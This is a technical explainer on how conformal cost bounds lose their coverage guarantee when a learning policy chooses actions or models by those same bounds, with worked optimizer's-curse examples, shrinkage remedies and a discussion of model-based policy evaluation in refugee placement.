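# Selection bias when a learning policy chooses actions by their own predicted cost bounds

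## Conformal cost bounds and what their coverage promises

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a range, or a one-sided limit, that contains the true outcome with a stated probability. An agent can use it to keep a cost low, such as harm to a patient, money lost, or the breach of a safety limit. The agent predicts the cost of each available action, adds a conformal safety margin, and takes the action with the lowest total. If the margin is built for a 10% error rate, one would expect the true cost to exceed that total in at most one decision out of ten.

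That expectation can be badly wrong. The 10% is an average over cases that were not selected by their totals. A total can be low because the action's true cost is low or because the model underestimates it, and an agent that looks for low totals picks both kinds of action. Underestimates are therefore more common among the actions it takes than among actions in general. This is the winner's curse, in which the option with the best-looking estimate tends to have an estimate that is too good. If the agent also learns, using the same bounds to revise how it chooses actions, the effect can enter at more than one point.

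### Contexts, actions, policies and costs

A context is what the agent observes before it acts, and an action is what it then does. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each context. A learning policy changes in response to data while it is in use. Cost is the quantity the agent must keep low. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same setting in *Conformal Policy Control*. In each round, an agent sees a context, draws an action from its policy, and then observes a reward and a loss. The loss, which is the cost here, measures how far the action violates the agent's constraints. One of their examples is a language model that answers medical questions, where the context is the question, the action is the answer, and the cost reflects the false claims in the answer.

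Calibration data are past cases that were not used to train the cost model. Each case consists of a context, an action chosen by an earlier policy, and the observed cost of that action.

### Building the bound

The simplest version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues from 2002. Their introductory example gives a two-sided interval, built from the absolute size of the prediction errors. The general procedure allows almost any measure of error, and the signed error gives an upper bound:

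1. Fit a model $\hat c(x,a)$ that predicts the cost of action $a$ in context $x$, using data separate from the calibration cases.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, compute the error $E_i = Y_i - \hat c(X_i, A_i)$, the true cost minus the predicted cost. A positive error is an underestimate.
3. Sort the errors, compute $k = (1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate one is willing to accept.
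4. For a new context $x$ and an action $a$, report the bound $U(x,a) = \hat c(x,a) + q$.

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so $q$ is the 90th smallest error and nine errors are larger. If $q$ is 2.3, an action with a predicted cost of 4 has a bound of 6.3.

Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ in the formula for $k$ keeps coverage from falling below the target. With 100 calibration cases instead of 99, the 90th smallest error is at least as large as 90% of the errors in the sample, but a bound built on it covers a new case with probability only 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula gives $k = 91$, so the bound uses the 91st smallest error. With eight cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the convention is to set $q$ to infinity. A finite 90% bound needs at least nine cases.

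Because $q$ is the same for every action, an agent that minimizes $U$ takes the same action it would have taken with no margin. The margin affects only the cost figure for that action and whether that figure passes some fixed limit. A common variant divides each error by an estimate of how noisy the outcome is, so that the margin is wide where outcomes are hard to predict. This changes the ranking, but it also gives the agent a second estimate that may be too low.

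### The rank argument

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables don't have to be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. These variables depend on each other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution the same.

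Suppose the new case (context, action and cost together) is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases. The model was fitted to other data, so it is a fixed function for these 100 cases, and their errors are therefore exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new case's error has each rank from 1 to 100 with probability 1/100, even given the 100 error values without knowing which case each belongs to.

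The bound holds exactly when the new error is no larger than $q$, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. If the new error has rank $j$ among all 100, then $j-1$ calibration errors lie below it, so the bound holds exactly when $j$ is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. In general, the probability is $k/(n+1)$, which is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, and ties can only raise it.

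The bounds hold at the stated rate even when the model is bad, although its large errors make $q$ large and the bounds loose. The argument requires treating the calibration cases and the new case alike, so the model must not train on the calibration cases. If it did, it would fit them too closely, their errors would be smaller than the error on a new case, and $q$ would be too low.

### What the probability averages over

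Written out, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \le U(X_{n+1}, A_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the probability runs over the $n$ calibration cases, which determine $q$, as well as over the context, action and cost of the new case. Imagine drawing 99 calibration cases, computing $q$, drawing one new case and checking whether its cost stays under its bound, then throwing all 100 cases away and starting again. At least 90% of such rounds succeed in the long run. This is marginal coverage.

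In practice, an operator typically uses one calibration set for many decisions, and the long-run coverage for that set may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this coverage for independent cases without ties. In the running example, which has 99 cases, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a true coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01. An operator who wants at least 90% coverage for most calibration sets, and not just on average over them, can run the same procedure with a somewhat smaller $\alpha$.

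The averaging over contexts is harder to deal with. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to make up the difference. The 95% figure therefore doesn't assure a young patient that their own range is likely to be right.

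A better guarantee would be conditional coverage, meaning that the bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each particular context and action. No method can guarantee this with finite bounds without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The textbook's short proof, adapted to costs, follows.

Suppose contexts vary continuously, so that no exact context comes up twice. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must then give an infinite bound at any context $x$ and action $a$, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. To see why, take any cost $y$, however large, and alter the distribution so that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ a case consists of exactly $x$, $a$ and $y$, and is otherwise drawn as before. The cost at $(x,a)$ is now always $y$, so the bound there must be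 at least $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But a sample of $n$ cases includes an altered case with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, so the method must behave almost identically under the original distribution. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that the bound is at least $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ there too. Since $y$ was arbitrary, the bound is infinite with at least that probability. If costs have a known ceiling, the bound equals the ceiling instead, which is just as useless. This happens even when the actual distribution is smooth and well-behaved, because the method has to guard against all the others.

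Weakening the demand to coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases helps little. Barber and colleagues note that one can meet this demand crudely by running the ordinary method at error rate $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses then fall in one group of share $\delta$, the miss rate inside that group cannot exceed $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and groups of one tenth, this means 99% bounds, and with 99 calibration cases $q$ becomes the largest error in the set instead of the 90th smallest. For groups of one twentieth, $k$ is 100 and the bound is infinite. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no method that meets the demand does essentially better than this crude one in expected interval width.

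When the cases fall into a modest number of groups fixed in advance, one can compute a separate $q$ from each group's own calibration cases, and coverage then holds within every group. The drawback is that each $q$ rests on fewer cases. If 99 cases are spread evenly over eleven groups, each group has nine, which is just enough for a 90% bound with $q$ equal to the group's largest error. A learning policy also makes it hard to fix the groups in advance, because the set of cases in which it takes a given action changes with every update.

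### Three ways in which a learning policy leaves the guarantee behind

A learning policy violates the assumptions of the rank argument in three ways. It chooses among bounds by their values, changes which actions occur, and reuses the calibration data to decide what to deploy. These often happen together, but each invalidates a different step of the argument and needs a different correction.

The guarantee applies to a case whose action is already fixed, but the agent computes $U$ for every action and chooses the action with the lowest value. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study this problem with one prediction set per action and a rule that takes the action with the best worst case, which for costs is the one with the lowest upper bound. They point out that even if each action's set covers that action's own outcome at the stated rate, the set for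 the chosen action may not. If there are two actions, and each one's bound is too low in a different tenth of contexts, the agent could choose the underestimated action in all of those contexts and so rely on a false bound in a fifth of its decisions. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, attribute the problem to a loss of exchangeability, because the calibration cases as a whole are no longer comparable with a case that a rule has selected. They therefore aim for coverage conditional on selection.

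An agent can always choose the actions with the lowest predicted costs and its bounds will still hold at the stated rate, provided the prediction errors have the same distribution for every context and action. Coverage can fall below that rate when low predictions tend to be underestimates. We should expect some of this when the model is fitted to limited and noisy data, since predictions are low partly because of noise.

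The change in which actions occur would be a problem even if the policy didn't use the bounds. The old policy chose the actions in the calibration cases. Suppose it took some rare action in 1% of cases, and the bound for that action was always false. Overall coverage could still be exactly 90%, with the other actions covered about 91% of the time. If a new policy takes the rare action in half of all cases and nothing else changes, coverage drops to about 45%. Choosing by value also changes the mix of cases, and this change is especially harmful because it favors the pairs of context and action whose predictions are too low.

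Prinster and colleagues observe that an agent knows how likely each candidate policy is to take an action, even though it does not know how the world will respond. In a stable environment, future cases differ from past ones only in these probabilities. The agent can therefore correct for this kind of change by reweighting the old cases according to how much more probable their actions are under the new policy than under the old one. This works for a policy fixed beforehand.

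Often the policy is not fixed beforehand, and the calibration data may be used both to choose it and to set the margin. An exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives the simplest example. Someone computes the average squared error of two trained models on the calibration cases, keeps the better model, and then uses the same cases to set its margin. The 90% guarantee no longer holds. The model may have been chosen partly because its errors on those cases happened to be small, and $q$ is one of those errors. The new case played no part in the choice, so its error can no longer be treated as interchangeable with the calibration errors.

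The temptation to select by estimated risk is stronger with policies than with models. Prinster and colleagues describe an operator who has data from a safe policy and several more aggressive candidates. The natural approach is to estimate each candidate's risk and deploy the most aggressive one that still looks safe, which favors candidates whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues distinguish descriptive use of conformal methods, which puts prediction sets around the actions of a given policy, from prescriptive use, in which the sets help to select the policy. Earlier guarantees for changed distributions cover only descriptive use. In prescriptive use, the deployed policy depends on the calibration data in a way those guarantees don't account for.

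More calibration data helps with the reuse problem but hardly at all with the others. As $n$ grows, $q$ converges to the true quantile of each model's errors, so chance has less and less influence on which candidate is selected from a fixed, finite list. This benefit is smaller if the learner keeps generating new candidates. Even a million cases from the old policy would still reflect that policy's mixture of actions, while an agent that seeks low totals will keep finding the contexts in which its model is too optimistic.

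## Choosing the lowest of several cost bounds: a worked example

James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described the winner's curse in decision analysis in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and its true value falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for other numbers of options. The average shortfall is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

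With costs, the signs flip and the agent picks the lowest estimate. The curse itself has a short proof. Let $\mu_a$ be the expected cost of action $a$ and $\hat c_a$ an unbiased estimate of it. Call the action with the lowest estimate $s$ and the action with the lowest true cost $t$. Then $\hat c_s \le \hat c_t$ and $\mu_s \ge \mu_t$, so

$$\hat c_s - \mu_s \le \hat c_t - \mu_t.$$

The right side averages zero because the action with the lowest true cost doesn't depend on the estimates. The left side must then average zero or less, so the policy underestimates the chosen action's cost on average, or at best estimates it correctly.

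Disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give new figures for three options with different true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 (the article had printed 0.22) and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%, and at three they are 0.07 and 98%.

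The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, restated as costs, two options cost the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low 75% of the time, and the agent picks the lowest. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too low only half the time and is right on average.

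### From estimates to bounds

The problem remains even when estimates come with margins of error. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for selected winners, such as the best policy in a randomized trial. Conformal upper bounds have the same problem, and a small example shows how large it can be.

Suppose an agent has $K$ actions in every context, each with an expected cost of 0. An action's realized cost is standard normal noise. The model predicts each action's expected cost with a standard normal error, independent of the noise and of the other predictions. The calibration cases come from an earlier policy that took actions at random.

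The calibration error is realized cost minus predicted cost, the difference of two independent standard normal variables. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, so the 90% margin, which is the error's 90th percentile, is $q = 1.28 \times 1.41 = 1.81$.

The agent takes the action with the lowest bound, which is also the action with the lowest prediction. Write $e_{\min}$ for that prediction, the smallest of $K$ standard normal errors. The bound is $e_{\min} + q$. Since the realized cost is still standard normal whatever the predictions were, it stays under this bound with probability $\Phi(e_{\min} + q)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Coverage is the average of this probability over all the values $e_{\min}$ can take:

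$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(e_{\min}+q) = \int \Phi(t+q)\,K\varphi(t)\,\big(1-\Phi(t)\big)^{K-1}\,dt,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and the factors after $\Phi(t+q)$ are the density of the smallest of $K$ errors. The table gives the results. They are the text's own calculation, by numerical integration, as are the other figures for this example and its variants below.

| Actions ($K$) | Average lowest prediction | Average lowest bound | Coverage of the chosen action |
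|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 90% |
| 2 | −0.56 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 5 | −1.16 | 0.65 | 71% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 0.27 | 60% |
| 100 | −2.51 | −0.70 | 26% |

With ten actions, an agent that estimates its risk at 10% has an actual risk of 40%. With a hundred actions, the upper bound it selects is, on average, below the expected cost of every action.

More calibration data would not change these figures, because the margin of 1.81 already assumes unlimited calibration data. A better model, with prediction errors half as large, would reduce the margin to 1.43 and raise coverage with ten actions to 74%. Coverage would also rise, to 71%, if half the variance of the prediction errors were common to all ten actions in a context. This could happen if a patient is sicker than the records suggest, which would affect the predictions for every treatment.

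### A limit on the damage, and two larger margins

However strong the selection, the failure rate has a ceiling. Suppose each action's bound fails with probability at most $\alpha$. If the chosen action's bound fails, then at least one of the $K$ bounds fails, so

$$\Pr(\text{chosen bound fails}) \le \Pr(\text{at least one bound fails}) \le \sum_{a=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{bound } a \text{ fails}) \le K\alpha.$$

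The probability that the chosen action's bound fails is at most $K\alpha$, however the agent chooses and however the errors depend on each other. For two actions at $\alpha = 0.1$, this limit is 20%, close to the 17% in the example. For five it is 50%, compared with an actual rate of 29%. For ten it is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. When $K\alpha$ is at most 1, the limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because an agent reaches it if no two bounds fail in the same context and the agent always picks the one that fails.

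The inequality also suggests a repair. If each bound is built for an error rate of $\alpha/K$, the chosen bound fails with probability at most $\alpha$. With ten actions this means 99% bounds and a margin of 3.29 instead of 1.81. The chosen action's coverage is then about 93%, above the 90% the agent asked for. The guarantee applies to all ten bounds simultaneously, so it still holds if the agent later changes how it chooses among the actions. The repair needs more data, because a finite bound at level $\alpha/K$ requires at least $K/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which is 99 for ten actions and 999 for a hundred. It also needs each action's bound to hold at the new level, and pooled calibration data guarantee this only on average over the actions in the data. The difference doesn't matter in the example because all actions behave alike.

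The other fix is to compute the margin only from the errors of chosen actions. The operator applies the lowest-prediction rule to new contexts, records the costs, and uses the 90th percentile of the prediction errors as the margin. Old data also works if the earlier policy chose actions at random. The operator keeps only the cases in which that policy took the action the rule would have picked, about one in ten when there are ten actions. Zheng and Jin develop a formal method for calibrating on the outcomes of chosen actions.

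In the example, this gives a margin of about 3.03 and coverage of 90%. The margin is smaller than 3.29 because it has to cover only the action that the agent takes. For the same reason, it is valid only for the selection rule that produced the errors. If the agent later chooses among a hundred actions, or combines the predictions with another score, the operator has to calibrate again.

The corrected bound is tighter than its margin suggests. It averages 3.03 − 1.54 = 1.49, compared with 1.81 for an action picked at random. The lowest of ten predictions varies less from context to context than a single prediction does, so less uncertainty remains once the margin covers its average error.

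### When selection does no harm

Selection is harmless if the bound for every action holds with probability $1-\alpha$ given all $K$ predictions. The predictions determine the agent's choice, so the bound for the chosen action also holds with that probability. This holds when prediction errors have the same distribution for every context and action, but in the example a low prediction is always an underestimate.

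Smith and Winkler explained the curse in similar terms, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Ordinary estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision-maker knows only the estimates when she chooses, so she needs figures that are right on average given the estimates. In their Bayesian remedy, she starts from a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary, updates it on the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

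Now suppose the actions differ, with each action's expected cost drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prediction adds a standard normal error as before. The ordinary conformal margin is still 1.81, since the true expected cost cancels out of the error. With ten actions, the bound for the chosen action holds 71% of the time, compared with 60% when the actions had the same expected cost, but this is still far below the 90% target.

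A prediction of −2 is, on average, half a real saving and half luck, so the posterior mean is −1. In general, the posterior mean is

$$m_0 + b\,(\hat c_a - m_0), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $m_0$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true expected costs, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every prediction toward the overall mean. In the example $b$ is 1/2. The remaining uncertainty about the expected cost has variance 1/2 and the noise in the outcome adds 1, which gives a 90% margin of 1.28 × $\sqrt{1.5}$ = 1.57. The bound $\hat c_a/2 + 1.57$ holds 90% of the time for the chosen action, whether it is one of two or one of a million.

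Shrinkage also works well with conformal calibration. If the operator shrinks the predictions by half and then computes an ordinary conformal margin from the errors of the shrunken predictions, the margin is again 1.57. These errors are independent of the predictions, so the agent can choose any action without lowering the coverage.

Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no correction for selection, because the posterior distribution already accounts for all the data, including the fact that an option had the best estimate. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this as the predominant view among Bayesians until recent years. The argument is sound when the posterior does use all the data. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculate what happens when it uses only the winner's own estimate. In one of their cases, higher effects are better,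 and the true effects of ten treatments have variance 1, half of it from a component shared by all ten. The measurement errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2. If the best treatment's measured effect is 3.25, shrinking that figure by itself gives 3.25/5 = 0.65. Including the other nine measurements gives 0.40, because their lower values are evidence that the shared component is small. An agent whose actions have a shared cost component can make the same mistake by shrinking each prediction separately.

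The correction also depends on whether the estimates are for different options or are repeated estimates of the same one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that runs many experiments. If the company tests many different product changes and launches those with good results, the ordinary posterior for each launched change is correct. If it tests a single change many times and uses only the tests that passed the launch criteria, the posterior needs an adjustment. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reports an equivalent result for repeated trials that count only when they produce at least two successes. Selection affects the inference if every trial has the same success probability, but not if the probability is drawn anew for each trial. By the same reasoning, a learner that retrains its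 cost model several times and keeps the lowest bound for a given action still needs to adjust for that choice, because shrinking the bound as if it were the only one corrects only part of the underestimate.

The remedy's most serious weakness is that it depends on the prior. In the original example, all ten actions have the same expected cost. If the agent wrongly believes that expected costs vary with a standard deviation of 1, it shrinks its estimates by half and adds 1.57. The chosen action's bound then holds 78% of the time, up from 60% without the remedy but still short of the intended 90%. An operator who checked the same bounds on actions taken at random would find that they held 92% of the time and conclude that they were slightly cautious.

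The agent can estimate the prior from data if it has enough past cases. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automated prompt optimization that shrinks the measured gains of selected prompts, cites a result known as Tweedie's formula. If estimates $y$ have normal errors with variance $s^2$, and $f$ is the density of the estimates across all options, then the posterior mean is

$$y + s^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y).$$

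The prior doesn't appear in the formula. In the lower tail of a bell-shaped $f$, the density is rising, so the formula moves low cost predictions up. But an agent looking for low costs needs the formula in that tail, where data are scarcest.

How much to shrink extreme predictions depends on how often extreme true values occur. Mudd and colleagues use a method that shrinks estimates less the further they are from the mean, to preserve the largest real effects. With both variances equal to 1 and a prior mean of 0, their formula shrinks a cost prediction of −6 to about −5.4, whereas the normal prior above shrinks it to −3. The smaller correction is more accurate if some actions really have costs that low, but if such predictions are nearly always model errors, it leaves almost all of the underestimate in place.

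No method can solve this problem without assumptions. Coverage given the predictions is a form of conditional coverage, so the impossibility result for conditional coverage applies when predictions vary continuously. Shrinkage avoids this result by making assumptions about how true costs and errors vary, but it then loses the main advantage of conformal prediction, which is that it works for any distribution.

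### Bounds of different widths

Selection can be unsafe even when predictions are right on average, if the margins are wrong. One variant of conformal prediction scales the margin by an estimate of the noise, so the agent can favor actions whose noise is underestimated.

Suppose every action has an expected cost of 0, the model predicts this correctly, and the noise is standard normal. The model's estimate of the noise's standard deviation is half the true value for a random half of the actions and double the true value for the rest. Calibration then multiplies each estimate by 1.69, which gives a margin of 0.84 where the noise is underestimated and 3.37 where it is overestimated. Bounds with the small margin hold 80% of the time and those with the large margin almost always hold, so overall coverage is 90%.

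Because the predictions are all equal, the agent takes an action with a small margin whenever one is available. With two actions this happens three times out of four, and coverage is 85%. With ten actions it happens in all but one in 1,024 decisions, and coverage is 80%. Coverage can't fall further here because the noise estimate has only two values. If a model occasionally underestimated the noise by a factor of ten, an agent with many actions would have much less reliable bounds to choose from.

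Shrinking the predictions would not help here, because they have no errors. The agent would have to shrink the noise estimates or use one of the two larger margins. Calibrating on chosen actions works even if the operator doesn't know whether the predictions or the noise estimates are causing the problem. But when margins differ between actions, changing how they are computed can change which action has the lowest bound, so the operator has to settle on the selection rule before collecting the errors.

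### A wrong bound and a wrong choice

An agent can be badly wrong about what an action will cost and still choose the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates errors in estimation from errors in choice for experiments that compare treatments. One gap is between the winner's estimate and the winner's true value, and the other is between the same estimate and the value of the truly best treatment. The difference between the two gaps is the regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best treatment.

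In the example where the ten actions really differ, the lowest prediction averages −2.18, but the action with that prediction has an average expected cost of −1.09, so the agent underestimates the cost of its action by 1.09 on average. The lowest true expected cost among the ten averages −1.54, so the average regret is 0.45. Shrinkage, which halves every prediction, removes the underestimate but not the regret, because the order of the predictions stays the same and the agent chooses the same action. The regret comes from noise in the predictions, and no other way of using the same predictions would reduce it. In the original example, where all actions cost the same, regret is zero even with a hundred actions and 26% coverage.

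Berman and colleagues find the same division in their simulations. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for minimizing regret. The best way to correct the winner's estimate depends on how much the treatments truly differ, and no method is best for every purpose. However, their treatments all have equally noisy outcomes. When some estimates are more reliable than others, a correction can change the choice.

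Suppose the expected costs of actions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One action has a predicted cost of −1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and a second has a predicted cost of −2 with an error of standard deviation 2. The shrinkage factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so the posterior means are −0.8 and −0.4. The second action therefore has the higher expected cost, even though its predicted cost is lower. Adding the same conformal margin to every prediction would not change their order, so a policy that picks the lowest bound would still choose the second action.

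A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a more concrete example. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. The first estimate is 50 and is exact. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had generated those nine estimates at random for boxes that each held 45 coins.

A wrong bound also leads to a wrong choice when the agent compares it with a fixed limit instead of another bound. Say the agent may act alone only if its 90% upper bound is at most 1, and must otherwise hand the decision to a person. In the original example with ten equal actions, each action's cost exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, more than the 10% that a 90% bound allows, so no action should pass. At least one action passes in 90% of decisions with the ordinary margin of 1.81, and in 19% with the margin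 of 3.03 calibrated on chosen actions.

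## Choosing a model or policy with the data that then certifies it

The selection bias that affects an agent's choice of actions can also arise when an operator chooses a cost model or decides whether to deploy an updated policy, if the operator uses the same data to make the choice and to certify that it is safe. More data will reduce the harm from chance errors in calibration, but not from systematic errors in the model.

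### Using a model to grade the policy it produced

Records of past decisions contain the outcome of the action taken, but not of the alternatives. Analysts therefore often fit a model that predicts the outcome of every action, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and report that prediction as the policy's expected benefit. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They write about benefits instead of costs, so the winner's curse makes the estimates too high.

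To find out how common the practice is, researchers searched ten years of articles in *Management Science*. A keyword search gave 875 results. A language model narrowed these to 111, which the researchers read in full, keeping 55. In each of the 55, the analysts had estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. Of these articles, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those 53 used the same fitted model to produce the policy and to evaluate it.

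Many of the 53 papers give no justification for the practice. Twenty-five papers cite the model's predictive accuracy, 19 cite stability (refitting the model on other samples gives similar results), and 7 cite calibration (predicted probabilities match observed frequencies). Other common justifications are that past actions were random, that the model family is rich enough to contain the truth, and that the policy was learned and evaluated on separate samples. Only nine papers report a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounts for the optimization.

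If the model's predictions are right on average for every action, and the evaluation uses separate data, then the estimated benefit is also right on average. The weak assumption is that the predictions are right for every action, because accuracy on past cases is little evidence of accuracy for actions that the old policy rarely took.

### Accurate models that agree and are wrong

Bastani and colleagues show with two constructions that the argument fails. In the first, the action is a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises linearly from 0 to a peak of 1 at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Past doses were random, and the analyst has unlimited data without noise. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.0033. This model predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit at that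 dose is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half gives the same line.

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely for a single dose. But they argue that small regions where a model is badly wrong are much more likely in problems with many personal characteristics and many actions.

A flexible model could fit the drop, but flexible models need regularization, which pulls poorly determined estimates toward zero to avoid fitting noise. The second construction shows that regularization is enough to cause the problem, even when the model family contains the truth. Refugees go to location A or location B, and their outcome depends on a personal characteristic $x$, with effect $b$, but not on the location, so no assignment can improve the average outcome. The old policy sent almost everyone to B, so the data barely distinguish an effect of $x$ in both locations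 from an effect only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits $b$ about equally between these two effects. The fitted model then implies that $x$ matters half as much in A as in B, so the policy that appears best sends people with high $x$ to B and people with low $x$ to A. Its predicted gain is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, although the true gain is zero.

A second ridge model, fitted to new data, splits $b$ in the same way and has the same bias. If an analyst chose the policy with one model and evaluated it with the other, the two accurate models would agree closely, but this would show only that the procedure is repeatable.

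A conformal bound on such a model fails too. Suppose $x$ is standard normal, $b$ is 4, the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of past refugees went to A. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 and unlimited data, the fitted model explains over 99% of the variation in expected outcomes among past cases. The operator sets a 90% margin using past cases that were not used to fit the model, which gives a lower bound on benefit, or equivalently an upper bound on cost. By the text's calculation, this bound holds in about 69% of cases under the new policy, and in 46% of those sent to A.

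The bias depends on the penalty. In the same example, the predicted gain is 0.72 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.001. Analysts normally reduce the penalty as data accumulate, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the bias then disappears in the long run if the model family is right. In their proof, they prevent this by making location A rarer as the sample grows. The construction therefore applies to actions that remain rare however large the data set is.

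### A simulation in which no policy can help

Kirk Bansak and co-workers proposed in 2018 that resettlement agencies use predicted employment to decide where to place refugees. Bastani and colleagues simulated placement across 43 locations, imitating the American data behind this proposal. In their simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal component and a location component. Since every location must be filled to capacity, moving people changes who finds work but not how many do on average.

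Each run trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to place 1,000 new ones. The method from the 2018 proposal, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, produced estimates of around 60% for employment gains that didn't exist. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Penalized logistic regression and a type of random forest designed to reduce bias also produced false gains, though smaller ones. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results because the order changed under other settings.

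They also evaluated the chosen placements with models refitted to resamples of the training data, as another team working on refugee placement had done. This removed most of the false gain for the random forests and some of it for the boosted trees, but none for the logistic regression, whose bias was the same in every resample.

The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can produce a large estimated gain when the true gain is zero, so a large estimate is weak evidence of success. It doesn't establish that real refugee matching fails.

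### Checking the policy against real outcomes

Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on held-out cases by inverse probability weighting (IPW). The analyst uses only cases in which the old policy happened to take an action that the new policy might also take, and weights each outcome by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the action is under the new policy than under the old one. No outcome has to be guessed. An augmented version (AIPW) adds a model to reduce the noise. With costs, $\pi_0$ for the old policy and $\pi$ for the new one, the estimate from $N$ held-out cases is

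$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat c(X_i,a)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat c(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the model-based estimate. The second corrects that estimate using the model's errors on real outcomes, and on average it cancels the bias of any model. In the example with two locations, each past case in A that matches the new policy gets a weight of 100, so the model's large errors there count fully.

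The method requires that the analyst know the old policy's probabilities, that the old policy gave some chance to every action the new one takes, and that the held-out cases play no part in choosing the new policy. Its estimates are also noisy, because the old and new placements seldom coincide. If the 43 locations were equally large, they would coincide for only about 23 of 1,000 refugees. In the simulation, IPW was right on average but too variable to be useful. Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized data sets the most dangerous, because they are large enough to produce a convincing model but too small for IPW to show that the model is wrong. They point to newer algorithms that look for policies whose improvement the data can confirm, rather than the policy with the highest estimate.

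The refugee-matching team has applied these methods to its own results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). It reports the following gains in percentage points, over employment rates of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Data | Model-based | AIPW | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
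| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Updated | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

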